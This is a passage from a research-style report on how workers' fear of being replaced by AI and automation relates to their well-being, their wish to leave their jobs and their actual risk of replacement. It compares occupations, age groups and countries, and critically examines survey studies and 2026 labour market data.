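points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This combines an online sample with Indian engineers, so it is only a rough guide. A fear that Ana lives with for a year could do much more harm than a single article, or she could get used to it.

There is no good evidence that fear of automation causes depression or an anxiety disorder. The French study applied diagnostic criteria, but it measured how automatable people's work was, and fear explained at most a modest part of the gap. There is about as much evidence that low mood causes fear as that fear causes low mood, since the engineers' bad moods came before their insecurity. The correlation between STARA awareness and low mood therefore probably reflects harm from fear, the effect of mood on fear and the influence of bad jobs, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

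Automation's effects on workers' mental health seem to depend on what the machines take over, how well managers treat people and how easily an employer can dismiss them, so the broader claim that automation damages mental health is too simple.

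## Which workers worry most, and do their worries match the risk?

Comparing occupations means asking how many people in each one expect or fear replacement, and how strongly that fear goes with poor well-being. Invoice clerks might worry about replacement more often than nurses do, for example, but a worried nurse might feel worse than a worried clerk. Most studies answer only one of these questions. Polls compare many occupations but rarely relate the fear to well-being. Most of the studies behind the usual correlations of 0.2 to 0.35 covered one occupation or a single mixed group, so they can't show in which occupations the link is stronger.

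### Office workers expect replacement more often than manual workers

*What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, has the best recent figures on how many workers think technology will replace them. In June and July 2026, a polling organisation surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for him in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. The 7,106 who had jobs rated how likely AI or automation was to replace their job within ten years. Jacobs counted "certain", "very likely" and "somewhat likely" as a high threat.

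| | White-collar workers | Manual and service workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5,151 | 1,955 |
| High threat | 40.4% | 28.8% |
| Low threat | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| No usable answer | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Jacobs describes this as concern about replacement, but the question was about likelihood, so it's closest to the first of the four STARA statements. Most people in both groups thought replacement unlikely. The gap between the groups was 11.6 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 14), so chance doesn't explain it.

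The Indian respondents could exaggerate the gap, though. Pollsters reached them online, 84% of them were white-collar, and they were more concerned about automation than people elsewhere. If each country supplied about a quarter of the workers, Indians made up roughly 29% of the white-collar group and 15% of the other. Suppose that Indians in every kind of job were 20 points more likely than everyone else to see a high threat. This would add only

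$$(0.29-0.15)\times 20\approx 3$$

points to the gap, so most of it would remain.

Earlier machines mainly threatened people who did routine manual work. Jacobs quotes Charlotte Brontë, who wrote in 1849 that new textile machinery "threw thousands out of work". Computers later took over much of the routine work in the middle of the pay scale, including clerical work like Ana's. AI can also do some of the non-routine thinking that professionals are paid for, which seems new.

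The survey's white-collar category is very broad. It puts Ana together with managers, engineers, sales staff and farm owners, and the 40% is an average over all of them. The survey also leaves the second question open, because Jacobs related the perceived threat to people's politics and to the guaranteed income at which they would quit, not to their well-being. (People who saw a greater threat would quit for slightly less.)

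### Hotel staff

Researchers seem to have studied hotel and restaurant workers the most. Their studies include the Turkish study of 301 hotel employees and others of hotels in China and restaurants in the United States. These studies mostly address the second question.

*The Association Between Smart Technology, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Algorithms (STARA) Awareness* (2023) reports a survey of 160 hotel employees in Jakarta, Indonesia, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The employees were chosen because they were easy to reach (a convenience sample). The researchers found a statistically significant relationship between STARA awareness, job stress, job insecurity and job satisfaction. The relationship may still be weak, because with 160 people a simple correlation of about 0.16 is enough to be significant, and that would account for less than 3% of the variation.

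The pandemic makes this result harder to interpret. Hotels lost most of their guests, so their staff had many reasons besides robots to feel stressed and insecure. Staff at the worst-hit hotels may also have thought their employers were the most eager to save money with machines. So the pandemic could have raised stress, insecurity and STARA awareness in the same people, without any of the three causing the others.

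How much can hotel workers tell us about employees in general? Imagine that fear of replacement correlates at 0.35 with exhaustion among hotel staff and at 0.15 among everyone else, and that hotel staff are 5% of the workforce. The correlation for employees in general would be about

$$0.05\times0.35+0.95\times0.15=0.16$$

However, if half of all studies were about hotels, averaging them would give 0.25. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the link is stronger in hotels. It could just as well be weaker, in which case the published studies would make the problem look smaller than it is.

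Studying a single occupation also changes what differences in scores reflect. Receptionists at one hotel all work beside the same check-in kiosk. If one scores 2 on STARA awareness and another scores 4, the kiosk can't explain the difference, but their temperament, savings or supervisor might. In a sample that mixed receptionists with plumbers, more of the variation would come from real differences in exposure to technology. General gloominess is therefore an especially serious rival explanation in studies of one occupation.

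Convenience samples also can't show how worried hotel workers are on average, because the researchers don't know who is missing. Correlations are usually somewhat less distorted by this kind of sampling, but they can still be wrong because staff who were so worried that they left the hotel can't fill in the questionnaire, and some who are too exhausted won't.

### Nurses and medical students

Most of the evidence on health workers is about which workers worry most, not whether their worries match the risk. *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses* pooled surveys of these nurses. On average, 28.3% believed that robots with AI would replace nurses, while 80.4% thought such robots would benefit the profession and 85.9% expected them to reduce the workload. Only 53.7% understood the concept of AI, so many were judging something they knew little about.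 A nurse can expect robots to replace some nurses without fearing for her own job, so the 28.3% is not directly comparable with the figures from Jacobs's survey.

In *Sociodemographic factors, anxiety and attitudes toward generative artificial intelligence among nurses*, nurses who were more anxious about AI replacing jobs had less positive attitudes towards AI, but such attitudes aren't a measure of well-being. The Ghanaian study of hospital workers did measure well-being, but its "awareness" may have meant familiarity with AI rather than fear of replacement. We still know little about whether this fear makes nurses or doctors feel worse.

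Medical students seem more worried than theatre nurses. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI in medical education*, cite British and Canadian surveys in which nearly half of medical students were concerned about AI's effect on their careers. Students have to choose a specialty they may practise for 40 years, so a threat a decade away matters more to them than to a surgeon near retirement.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 657 students at a medical university in Dalian, China, to test whether STARA awareness changes the strength of the link between students' belief that AI is useful and their intention to keep using it. They concluded that it does, but their figures don't support this. The effect they report (0.0039) appears in their table as a standard error, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.0055 to 0.0104, which includes zero.

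The scoring is also confusing because the researchers list STARA awareness among the scales they scored in reverse, so a high score may mean less fear. At one point they wrongly expand STARA as "Social, Trustworthy, Alive, Responsive, and Automated". The study did not measure anxiety or any other aspect of well-being, and despite its title, it adds little to either question.

### Computer science students

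Computer science students may help build the technology they worry about. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 of them at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25. Students rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The average was 4.54 both for being stressed or anxious about career prospects because of AI and for thinking that AI could replace their future roles.

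Only 11 of the 28 students agreed with the stress statement, answering 5 or higher. Twelve chose the midpoint, 4, and five disagreed. The researchers conclude that these students experience significant anxiety, citing the 23 who answered 4 or higher, but that count includes the 12 who were neutral. For the whole group to reach the published average of 4.54, the 11 who agreed must have averaged at least 5.8, so a minority of the students were very anxious.

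The students interviewed thought software engineering and web development were vulnerable, partly because AI could do the work of junior developers, and they considered quantum computing and AI research safer. But one graduate student who planned to work in AI worried that too many others would do the same, and another feared being laid off even after getting an AI job at a big technology company. International students had an extra reason to worry, even if their chance of being replaced was the same as their Canadian classmates', because they needed a job after graduation to stay in Canada.

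Farooqi and colleagues recruited participants through flyers in a university building and by word of mouth. Anxious students were probably more likely than calm ones to sign up for interviews about AI and jobs. The statement about stress also names AI as the cause, so a student who was anxious about rent, exams and AI would have to work out how much of the anxiety was due to AI before answering.

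### Does the worry hurt more in some occupations?

Nobody seems to have compared the link between fear of replacement and well-being across occupations using the same questions. Lordan and Stringer found that automatable work went with worse mental health in some Australian industries and not in others, but they measured exposure to automation rather than fear of replacement. Comparing correlations from separate studies can't reliably show whether the link differs by occupation, because the questionnaires, countries and years also differ.

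A proper comparison would need a lot of people. Suppose the true correlation with exhaustion is 0.35 in one occupation and 0.20 in another, the two ends of the usual range. On the converted scale used for intervals, these become 0.365 and 0.203. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.365-0.203}\right)^2+3\approx 600$$

people in each occupation. Hardly any study of STARA awareness has 600 people in total. A large survey that already covers many occupations, like the one Jacobs used, could make the comparison if it included the STARA statements and a measure of burnout or anxiety.

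### Do the most exposed people worry most?

Jacobs concludes that people see the greatest risk in the same occupations where early evidence suggests AI might automate work. That holds for his two broad groups. It also fits the British finding that administrative staff feared more for their occupation than education staff did, and the French finding that workers in automatable jobs more often feared losing them.

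For individuals, the match is poor. The correlation between having a white-collar job and seeing a high threat can be worked out from the survey's percentages:

$$r=(0.404-0.288)\sqrt{\frac{0.725\times0.275}{0.372\times0.628}}\approx 0.11$$

Here 0.725 is the share of workers with white-collar jobs, and 0.372 is the share of all workers who saw a high threat. Squaring 0.11 gives about 0.01, so the type of job explains roughly 1% of the differences in who sees a high threat. Finer categories would explain more, since clerks and managers probably differ. But most of the variation would almost certainly remain unexplained, because people in the same job disagree so much, as the two storeroom assistants in the first New Zealand study did.

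Groups at higher risk of being replaced by technology worry somewhat more than others, but how much a person worries is a poor guide to their own risk, so researchers can't use one as a measure of the other.

### The old forecasts and the labour market in late 2026

It is harder to judge whether people worry too much, because that depends on what happens next. Gartner's forecast that technology would take a third of jobs by 2025 was clearly too high. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

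That rate makes the labour market look healthier than it was. Unemployment fell from 4.1% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. Unemployed people had been out of work for 27.4 weeks on average, the longest since December 2021. A low unemployment rate also can't show what is happening in a few exposed occupations.

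Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count includes only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. Goldman's model, which is meant to capture the overall effect, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

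Companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable over those five months, so much of the drop probably reflects changes in companies' plans or in the reasons they chose to give. Neither month's count is a good measure of how many jobs AI is replacing.

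The losses fall roughly where Jacobs's respondents expected. Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a late-October Goldman memo that also named finance, telecommunications and administrative services, which include work like Ana's. Construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, so AI has created work for some manual workers so far, though that work may last only until the buildings are finished.

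Call centres show what replacement can look like in an occupation many people expected to disappear. Worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

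A fall of 5.3% in under three years means that most call centre workers had little reason to expect dismissal in any given month. But in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Call centre workers therefore had more reason to fear ending up in a worse job than never working again, but the STARA scale has no statement about pay or the quality of the next job.

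Newer forecasts are lower than Gartner's but still substantial. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports the bank's latest projection, which amounts to about 9% of workers. In Jacobs's survey, 37% of workers thought that replacement was at least somewhat likely within ten years. If Goldman is right, and all the displaced workers come from this group, the average person in it has a chance of about

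$$\frac{0.09}{0.37}\approx 0.24$$

of losing their job to AI. Most people would call something "somewhat likely" only if its chance were higher than one in four, so by this standard the worried workers are too pessimistic. But the comparison is rough. Goldman's forecast could be too low, and the survey covered four countries.

The absence of a wave of AI layoffs in 2026 doesn't prove the worried workers wrong either. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the bank regards the expected wave as only delayed. If that is correct, the next recession will be a much better test of people's fears than 2026, when employers did little hiring or firing.

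### Younger and older workers

Younger workers generally see a higher risk of being replaced by technology. They had higher STARA awareness in the first New Zealand study. In Jacobs's survey, workers aged 41 or under saw a higher risk than older workers, whatever they valued about their work. Among people who worked mainly for the pay, 38% of the younger group and 23% of the older group saw a high threat.

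Part of that gap may come from a difference between countries. Indians made up 36% of the survey's 18- to 29-year-olds but less than 10% of those aged 55 or over, and Indians were more concerned about automation. This can't explain the New Zealand result, so younger workers probably do worry more, though perhaps by less than 15 points.

Workers can like a technology and still expect it to replace them. In *Sociodemographic factors, anxiety and attitudes toward generative artificial intelligence among nurses*, younger nurses had more positive attitudes to AI than older ones. A young nurse or programmer may have a good idea of what AI can replace because they enjoy using it.

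There is less evidence on whether the worry affects younger people more. In New Zealand, age changed how strongly STARA awareness was linked to wanting to leave a job, and research in Egypt found something similar. But the New Zealand researchers found no such difference for depressed mood or cynicism.

Labour market data suggest that young people in exposed occupations have good reason to worry. Unemployment among young American technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers as a whole. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Stanford study that put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level. Employers can cause such a shortfall without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. The STARA scale would miss many of the people affected, because it measures workers'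 worries about the jobs they have, and these people were never hired.

Older workers may be less likely to lose their jobs to AI, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that among workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI, those aged 35 and over have been hurt most. Older employees with low scores may therefore be judging their chances fairly but still underestimating how much a layoff would hurt them.

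## Do the findings hold across countries and cultures?

In most countries studied, people who fear being replaced by technology also feel worse or are keener to leave their jobs. It is much less clear whether this link is equally strong everywhere, and the published averages can't be used to tell which country's workers are most afraid. Researchers often treat these three claims as one, but each needs different evidence.

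| Claim | What researchers need to support it |
|---|---|
| The link exists in many countries | Questions about the same idea, and a separate result from each country |
| The link is equally strong | Answers that rise equally with fear in each country, comparable samples, and enough people to detect a difference |
| Workers in one country are more afraid on average | The same answers from equally frightened people, samples that represent each workforce, and surveys from about the same time |

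Psychologists check the questions by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a scale works in the same way in different groups. They treat a person's answer to each statement as

$$\text{answer}=\tau+\lambda\times\text{fear}+\text{error}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of fear, and $\tau$ is the answer expected from someone at zero on the fear scale. If the same statements belong together in every country, the scale has configural invariance. If $\lambda$ is also equal across countries, the scale has metric invariance, and researchers can compare how strongly fear is linked to something else. They can compare averages only if $\tau$ is equal too (scalar invariance).

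### How a false national difference can arise

Suppose Ana's firm has a branch abroad, where the clerks are exactly as afraid of the invoice software as Ana's colleagues are. A translator turns "I am personally worried" into a milder phrase, closer to "I sometimes think about". The clerks abroad find this easier to agree with and answer one point higher on each of the three worry statements. Their average STARA score rises by

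$$\frac{0+1+1+1}{4}=0.75$$

In the first New Zealand study, 0.75 points was about one standard deviation. Anyone comparing the two offices would conclude that the clerks abroad were much more afraid, even though only the wording differed.

A shift that is the same for everyone leaves correlations unchanged, but habits of answering can distort those as well. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and this tendency may vary more in some countries than in others. Imagine that fear and exhaustion truly correlate at 0.20 in both countries, but that in one of them the habit of agreeing accounts for 20% of the variation in each score. The correlation there would be

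$$0.8\times0.20+0.20=0.36$$

That could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference. If the true correlation were zero, the same habit would still produce a correlation of 0.20, so even the existence of a link is not completely certain.

Careful translation doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire will work as planned. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* studied domestic and international students at a Chinese university. The researchers had their questionnaire translated and then translated back, and two professors reviewed both versions. In a pilot with 326 students, the six statements meant to measure attitudes to AI and confidence in using it fell into a single group. The students didn't separate the two ideas as the researchers did, even though the translation may have been accurate.

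### Which scales have passed the test

Nobody seems to have tested whether the four STARA statements work in the same way in different countries. The closest evidence, which is fairly encouraging, comes from scales of ordinary job insecurity. *The Job Insecurity Scale* reports that four statements by the Belgian psychologist Hans De Witte worked in the same way in Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Britain.

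Results from more varied countries are less consistent. In *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, Barbaranelli, Görgens‐Ekermans and colleagues tested two nine-statement scales on 486 Americans, 629 Chinese, 482 Italians and 345 South Africans. They found that only some of the statements worked the same way in all four countries, which is called partial invariance. Fischmann, De Witte and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a short and generic Qualitative Job Insecurity Scale (QUAL-JIS)*, also found partial scalar invariance between two countries for a scale measuring the fear of losing valued features of a job. Researchers can still use such scales to compare countries if they allow for the statements that work differently, but simply comparing average scores can mislead.

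A scale of psychological responses to robots passed all three levels of the test in Britain and the United States, according to *The positive–negative–competence (PNC) model of psychological responses to representations of robots*. The researchers first let the loadings and intercepts differ between the countries, then forced them to be equal and checked that the model still fitted almost as well. On one index of fit, where 1 is perfect, they allowed a drop of no more than 0.010 at each step. This was an easier test than most because British and American respondents read the questions in the same language. Someone with the right data could run the same check on the STARA statements in an afternoon.

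### The United States, Australia and New Zealand

In *Technological disruption and employment* (2020), Brougham and Haar studied employees in the United States and Australia as well as New Zealand. Khalifa and Shehata cite the study as evidence that people who see a greater threat from technology feel less secure in their jobs, and that this insecurity is associated with wanting to leave. The outcomes were job insecurity and turnover intention, so the study supports a claim about attitudes to work more than one about anxiety or depression.

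The choice of countries also limits what the study can show about culture. All three share a language, so translation is not a problem, but they are also culturally similar. A link that appears in all three could still be absent in Japan or Brazil.

Brougham and Haar (2023), in *Employee perceptions of disruption knowledge*, surveyed these countries again, with 505 Americans, 505 New Zealanders and 506 Australians. (Haar's later New Zealand survey also had 505 respondents, so it probably used the same sample.) Employees who knew more about automation, and had researched it more, planned their careers more, were more satisfied with them and did more training. Those who planned more were also more satisfied and trained more, but more satisfied employees trained less. The pattern was largely the same in each country.

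STARA awareness, by contrast, was associated with lower career satisfaction in the first New Zealand study. The two results are compatible, because an employee who has looked into automation and made a plan may well be happier than one who only worries about it.

Even with about 505 people per country, researchers could miss a moderate difference between countries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would have to be about as large as the gap between correlations of 0.20 and 0.36. "Largely replicated" therefore means that the links appeared in each country, not necessarily that they were equally strong.

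### What Khalifa and Shehata found in Egypt

Egypt is a more demanding test because, according to Khalifa and Shehata, two features of its culture might weaken the link between technological threat and wanting to leave. One was collectivism, the degree to which people see themselves as part of close groups that support them in return for loyalty. Supportive colleagues might reduce the fear. The other was a short-term orientation, because people who focus on the present may worry less about what machines will do in ten years. Khalifa and Shehata still predicted that the link would hold.

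The researchers surveyed 348 full-time private-sector employees in March and April 2024. They sent the questionnaire on WhatsApp to 38 friends and professional contacts, who passed it on to others. They measured the threat with three of the four STARA statements, leaving out the one about the respondent's industry, and job insecurity with three of De Witte's statements. All the statements were in Arabic.

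All their predictions held, but the sizes matter:

- Employees one point higher on perceived threat scored about 0.40 points higher on wanting to leave, apart from any effect through job insecurity.
- The path through job insecurity added 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024 points (95% interval 0.001 to 0.054).
- That path was weaker among older employees.

Job insecurity is a statistically significant mediator, but it accounts for only about 6% of the total link between the threat and the wish to leave (0.024 out of 0.424). If people wanted to leave mainly because they feared dismissal, this share should have been much larger.

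Age changed the small part. The researchers recorded age in bands of about ten years. For someone $A$ bands above the average age, the estimated path through job insecurity is roughly

$$0.30\times(0.08-0.11A)$$

For a younger employee, one standard deviation (1.09 age bands) below the average age, this gives 0.060. For an older employee, one standard deviation above the average, the result is slightly negative but too small to distinguish from zero. Khalifa and Shehata attribute the difference to older people coping better with stress.

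This resembles Brougham and Haar's finding in New Zealand that young people who felt threatened were especially likely to want to leave. But Brougham and Haar tested whether age changed the link between feeling threatened and wanting to leave, while Khalifa and Shehata tested only whether age changed the link between job insecurity and wanting to leave. Khalifa and Shehata's results therefore don't show whether the much larger direct link between feeling threatened and wanting to leave (0.40) also weakens with age.

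One New Zealand result did not repeat in Egypt. Younger New Zealanders saw more of a threat (a correlation of −0.29 between age and STARA awareness), but among Egyptians age and perceived threat were unrelated (−0.01). The difference is too large to put down to chance.

The Egyptian data have an odd feature, though. Age and years with the employer were also unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, although older people have had more time to build up long service. If the two really were independent in this sample, about

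$$55\times\frac{62+27}{348}\approx 14$$

of the 55 employees aged 21 to 30 would have worked for the same employer for at least 16 years, which means starting before they turned 15. Careless answers or a mistake in the data seem more likely. Either could distort the results on age, so those results need repeating.

### Collectivism within one country

In their other 2025 article, *Perceived threat of technological disruption, job insecurity, and turnover intention in Egypt*, Khalifa and Shehata measured how collectivist and how long-term in outlook each employee was. They call it a replication study because it repeats earlier research from other countries. It also used an online survey of 348 full-time private-sector employees, so the two articles may well describe the same people. If so, the articles' agreement on the basic links adds no new evidence.

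Employees who perceived more of a threat again had a stronger wish to leave, and the link was both direct and through job insecurity. The link through job insecurity was weaker among more collectivist employees, which fits the idea that close groups ease the fear. The researchers also tested long-term orientation, but in their summary they mention a moderating effect only for collectivism.

Khalifa and Shehata's two articles may be compatible, though they appear to disagree. In the one on age, they suggest that psychological responses to STARA awareness "may be universally applicable", while in the other they find that a cultural value makes a difference. The second finding comes from comparing individual Egyptians with each other, which can't show how whole countries differ. For example, collectivist employees might suffer less than their compatriots because their colleagues help them, even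 if employees in collectivist countries suffer more on average because those countries pay less to people who lose their jobs.

Results from one country are also too little evidence for the suggestion that responses are universal. In Egypt the correlation between perceived threat and wanting to leave was 0.43, compared with 0.29 in the first New Zealand study. On the converted scale used earlier for intervals, the difference is 0.16, with a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.37, so the link could be equally strong in both countries or considerably stronger in Egypt.

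### The link varies a lot in size

The correlation between fear of technology and job insecurity is one of the few that researchers have reported in several countries.

| Sample | People | Correlation with job insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, service employees | 120 | 0.11 |
| Egypt, private sector | 348 | 0.23 |
| China, private companies | 303 | 0.66 |
| Online workers, mostly American and Indian | 404 | 0.71 |
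| Average of 17 samples | 5,931 | 0.26 |

Chance can't explain correlations that range from 0.11 to 0.71, and culture doesn't explain them well either. Khalifa and Shehata describe Egypt as far more collectivist than China and the United States, and those two countries supplied all of one high-correlation sample and about half of the other. But New Zealand, also more individualist than Egypt, has the lowest correlation. Differences in questionnaires, recruitment and year could each have had a large effect.

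The average in the last row comes from *Opportunity or threat?* (Song, Zeng and Su, 2026), a meta-analysis of how working with AI relates to employees' performance and innovation, covering 106 samples and 54,726 people. It includes "AI crisis awareness", the perception that AI may replace one's job or devalue one's skills, and cites Brougham and Haar for the concept. Employees with more of this awareness performed somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.23 across 15 samples) and were somewhat less innovative (−0.17 across 12).

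Neither outcome is a measure of well-being, but the average finding for innovation is less hopeful than some individual studies. In the Chinese hotel study, more worried employees described themselves as more creative, whereas on average across the research, greater worry was associated with less innovation.

Results also vary widely around these averages. Based on the published statistics, the true correlation between this fear and performance in a new study would probably fall between −0.51 and 0.09. Some of this variation may come from differences between countries, but it could equally come from differences between occupations or questionnaires.

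### East and West

Song and colleagues also compared Eastern and Western samples. They expected AI to help Western employees more, arguing that people in individualist cultures use it more freely for their own purposes, while those in Eastern cultures rely more on managers' guidance and worry more about losing skills.

| Outcome | Eastern samples | Western samples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.26 (62 samples) | 0.51 (18 samples) |
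| Innovation | 0.37 (47 samples) | 0.34 (8 samples) |

The difference for performance was statistically significant, and the one for innovation was not. Song and colleagues had too few studies to compare cultures on fear of AI alone, so they combined it with how much people use AI, how autonomous and humanlike the AI is, and how skilled people are with it. The first row therefore doesn't show whether fear of AI does more harm in the East.

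This mixture can create a cultural gap by itself. Suppose fear correlates at −0.23 with performance and everything else at 0.45, in both East and West. If a quarter of the Eastern results concerned fear and none of the Western ones did, the Eastern average would be

$$0.75\times0.45+0.25\times(-0.23)\approx0.28$$

compared with 0.45 in the West. The shares are invented, but they show that the published gap could arise largely from which topics researchers chose to study in each region.

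Researchers also disagree about which cultures are collectivist. Song and colleagues treat Eastern cultures as collectivist, and most of the Eastern research they list comes from China or nearby. Khalifa and Shehata include China among the "individualist cultures" of earlier studies because they are comparing it with Egypt. Two research teams can therefore draw opposite conclusions about collectivism from the same Chinese result.

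Research on ordinary job insecurity has tested national culture more directly. *Being Tough Versus Tender* used data on 20,988 employees in 17 countries. On average across these countries, insecure employees were less satisfied with their jobs, and the drop was larger in countries that place more value on status, success and material rewards (which the researchers call masculinity values). The link between insecurity and commitment to the employer did not vary with these values. Perhaps losing a job threatens more of what people care about in those countries. Fear of automation might follow the same pattern, though nobody seems to have checked.

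The number of countries matters most in such research. With 17 countries, a national trait must correlate at about 0.48 with the strength of the link for the result to be significant. Moy, Van Dyne and Hattrup (2023) studied national culture, job insecurity and people's chances of finding other work among 28,674 participants in 35 countries. With that many countries, the threshold falls to about 0.33. With only three, it rises to 0.997. A comparison of two or three countries can therefore hardly ever show that culture explains their differences, however many people take part.

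### Unemployment insurance and job protection

Institutions may matter as much as values. Job protection should reduce the fear itself because it makes dismissal less likely. Unemployment insurance reduces the financial loss from dismissal. In terms of appraisal theory, people should then feel better able to cope, so the same amount of fear should do them less harm.

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of workers in several countries, found that workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have strong safety nets, had the most positive views of how automation affects pay and job security. Workers in Australia, Britain and the United States had neutral or negative views, and Americans were the most pessimistic.

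Those two groups of countries also differ in trade unions, labour law and language, so the safety net may not be the cause. The survey covered opinions of automation, so it doesn't show whether workers who fear automation have better well-being in Germany than in the United States.

A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. In the French study, automatable work was associated with much more fear of dismissal in the private sector than in the better-protected public sector. The two sectors share a national culture, so job protection is a more convincing explanation. Khalifa and Shehata, who studied only private employees, expect the link between technological threat and job insecurity to be weaker among public employees.

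Researchers could test whether unemployment insurance weakens the link between fear of automation and anxiety by following workers through a change in the rules. If a government raised benefits for people over 50, for example, the link should weaken among 51-year-olds but not among 49-year-olds. No study of STARA awareness seems to have done this.

### Why polls don't give a league table of fear

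Differences in average STARA scores between samples may not reflect differences between countries. The first New Zealand sample averaged 1.7, below the scale's midpoint, and the Egyptian sample averaged 3.38, above it. But the New Zealanders answered four statements in English in 2015, while the Egyptians answered three in Arabic in 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Researchers also recruited the two samples differently, and neither was random.

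The gap between the two countries may be partly due to when the surveys were done. Massey University reported that by 2017, 80% of a larger New Zealand sample thought their job couldn't be automated, compared with 87.5% in the first study. Some of the difference between the countries is probably real, since the average in Haar's later New Zealand survey was still only 2.1, but nobody can say how much.

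The number of statements varies elsewhere too. Wu and colleagues used seven with medical students in China, adapted to refer to the students' future careers.

Polls that ask everyone the same question at the same time avoid some of these problems. Jacobs's 2026 survey of workers in four countries is the best recent example. Its Indian respondents were the most concerned, but they aren't representative of India's whole workforce.

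*What is Work For?* reports that workers in the British and American samples of that survey thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. A poll about "jobs in this country" will therefore make the same people look more worried than a poll about "your job". Those who worked mainly for the pay were the most worried about society, while those who worked for community or status were more worried about their own jobs. Two countries could therefore differ in average fear partly because their workers want different things from work.

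National differences may also be small. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) found that employees' anxiety about AI differed only slightly between world regions. That study was about whether people accept AI as a tool, so its measure of anxiety is only loosely related to fear of replacement.

### Where the evidence comes from

Research on fear of replacement relies heavily on participants from China, whereas psychology usually relies too heavily on Americans and Europeans. Most of the 35 studies in the review of employee well-being took place in Asia, and 62 of the 80 performance samples that Song and colleagues could classify were Eastern. The table shows what researchers have mainly related to this fear in each region.

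| Region | What researchers have mainly studied | What is thin or missing |
|---|---|---|
| China | Burnout, exhaustion, depression, performance | Representative samples; follow-up over months or years |
| South Korea and Indonesia | Service performance, job stress, job satisfaction | Anxiety and depression |
| India and Pakistan | Job insecurity, turnover intention, burnout | Studies with the full STARA scale |
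| Australia and New Zealand | Depressed mood, cynicism, career attitudes | A published figure for anxiety |
| United States | Job insecurity, engagement, intentions to innovate | Well-being |
| Europe | Burnout, job satisfaction, anxiety symptoms | Studies with the STARA scale; most used other measures |
| Turkey and Egypt | Engagement, turnover intention | Well-being |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Learning and well-being in Ghanaian hospitals | Studies that clearly measured fear |
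| Latin America | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

The evidence that the link exists in many countries is stronger for the wish to leave than for well-being. Priyadarshi and Premchandran connected automation, job insecurity and turnover intention in India, and Turkish hotel employees who saw technology as an obstacle were also more eager to leave. For low mood, the closest match is still between the findings from New Zealand and Romania.

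Newer studies are starting to fill some of the gaps. Egyptian research had focused on the wish to leave, but in 2026 Khalifa, Marmouche and Rouby extended it to well-being with a study of technological disruption, age and psychological distress. In Lithuania, *Techno-overload and employee outcomes* examines how being overloaded by technology relates to job insecurity, the wish to leave and occupation insecurity. Latin America is the most obvious place to study next, because many workers there have informal jobs without dismissal protection or unemployment insurance, and fear of being replaced may do more harm where losing a job means losing all income.
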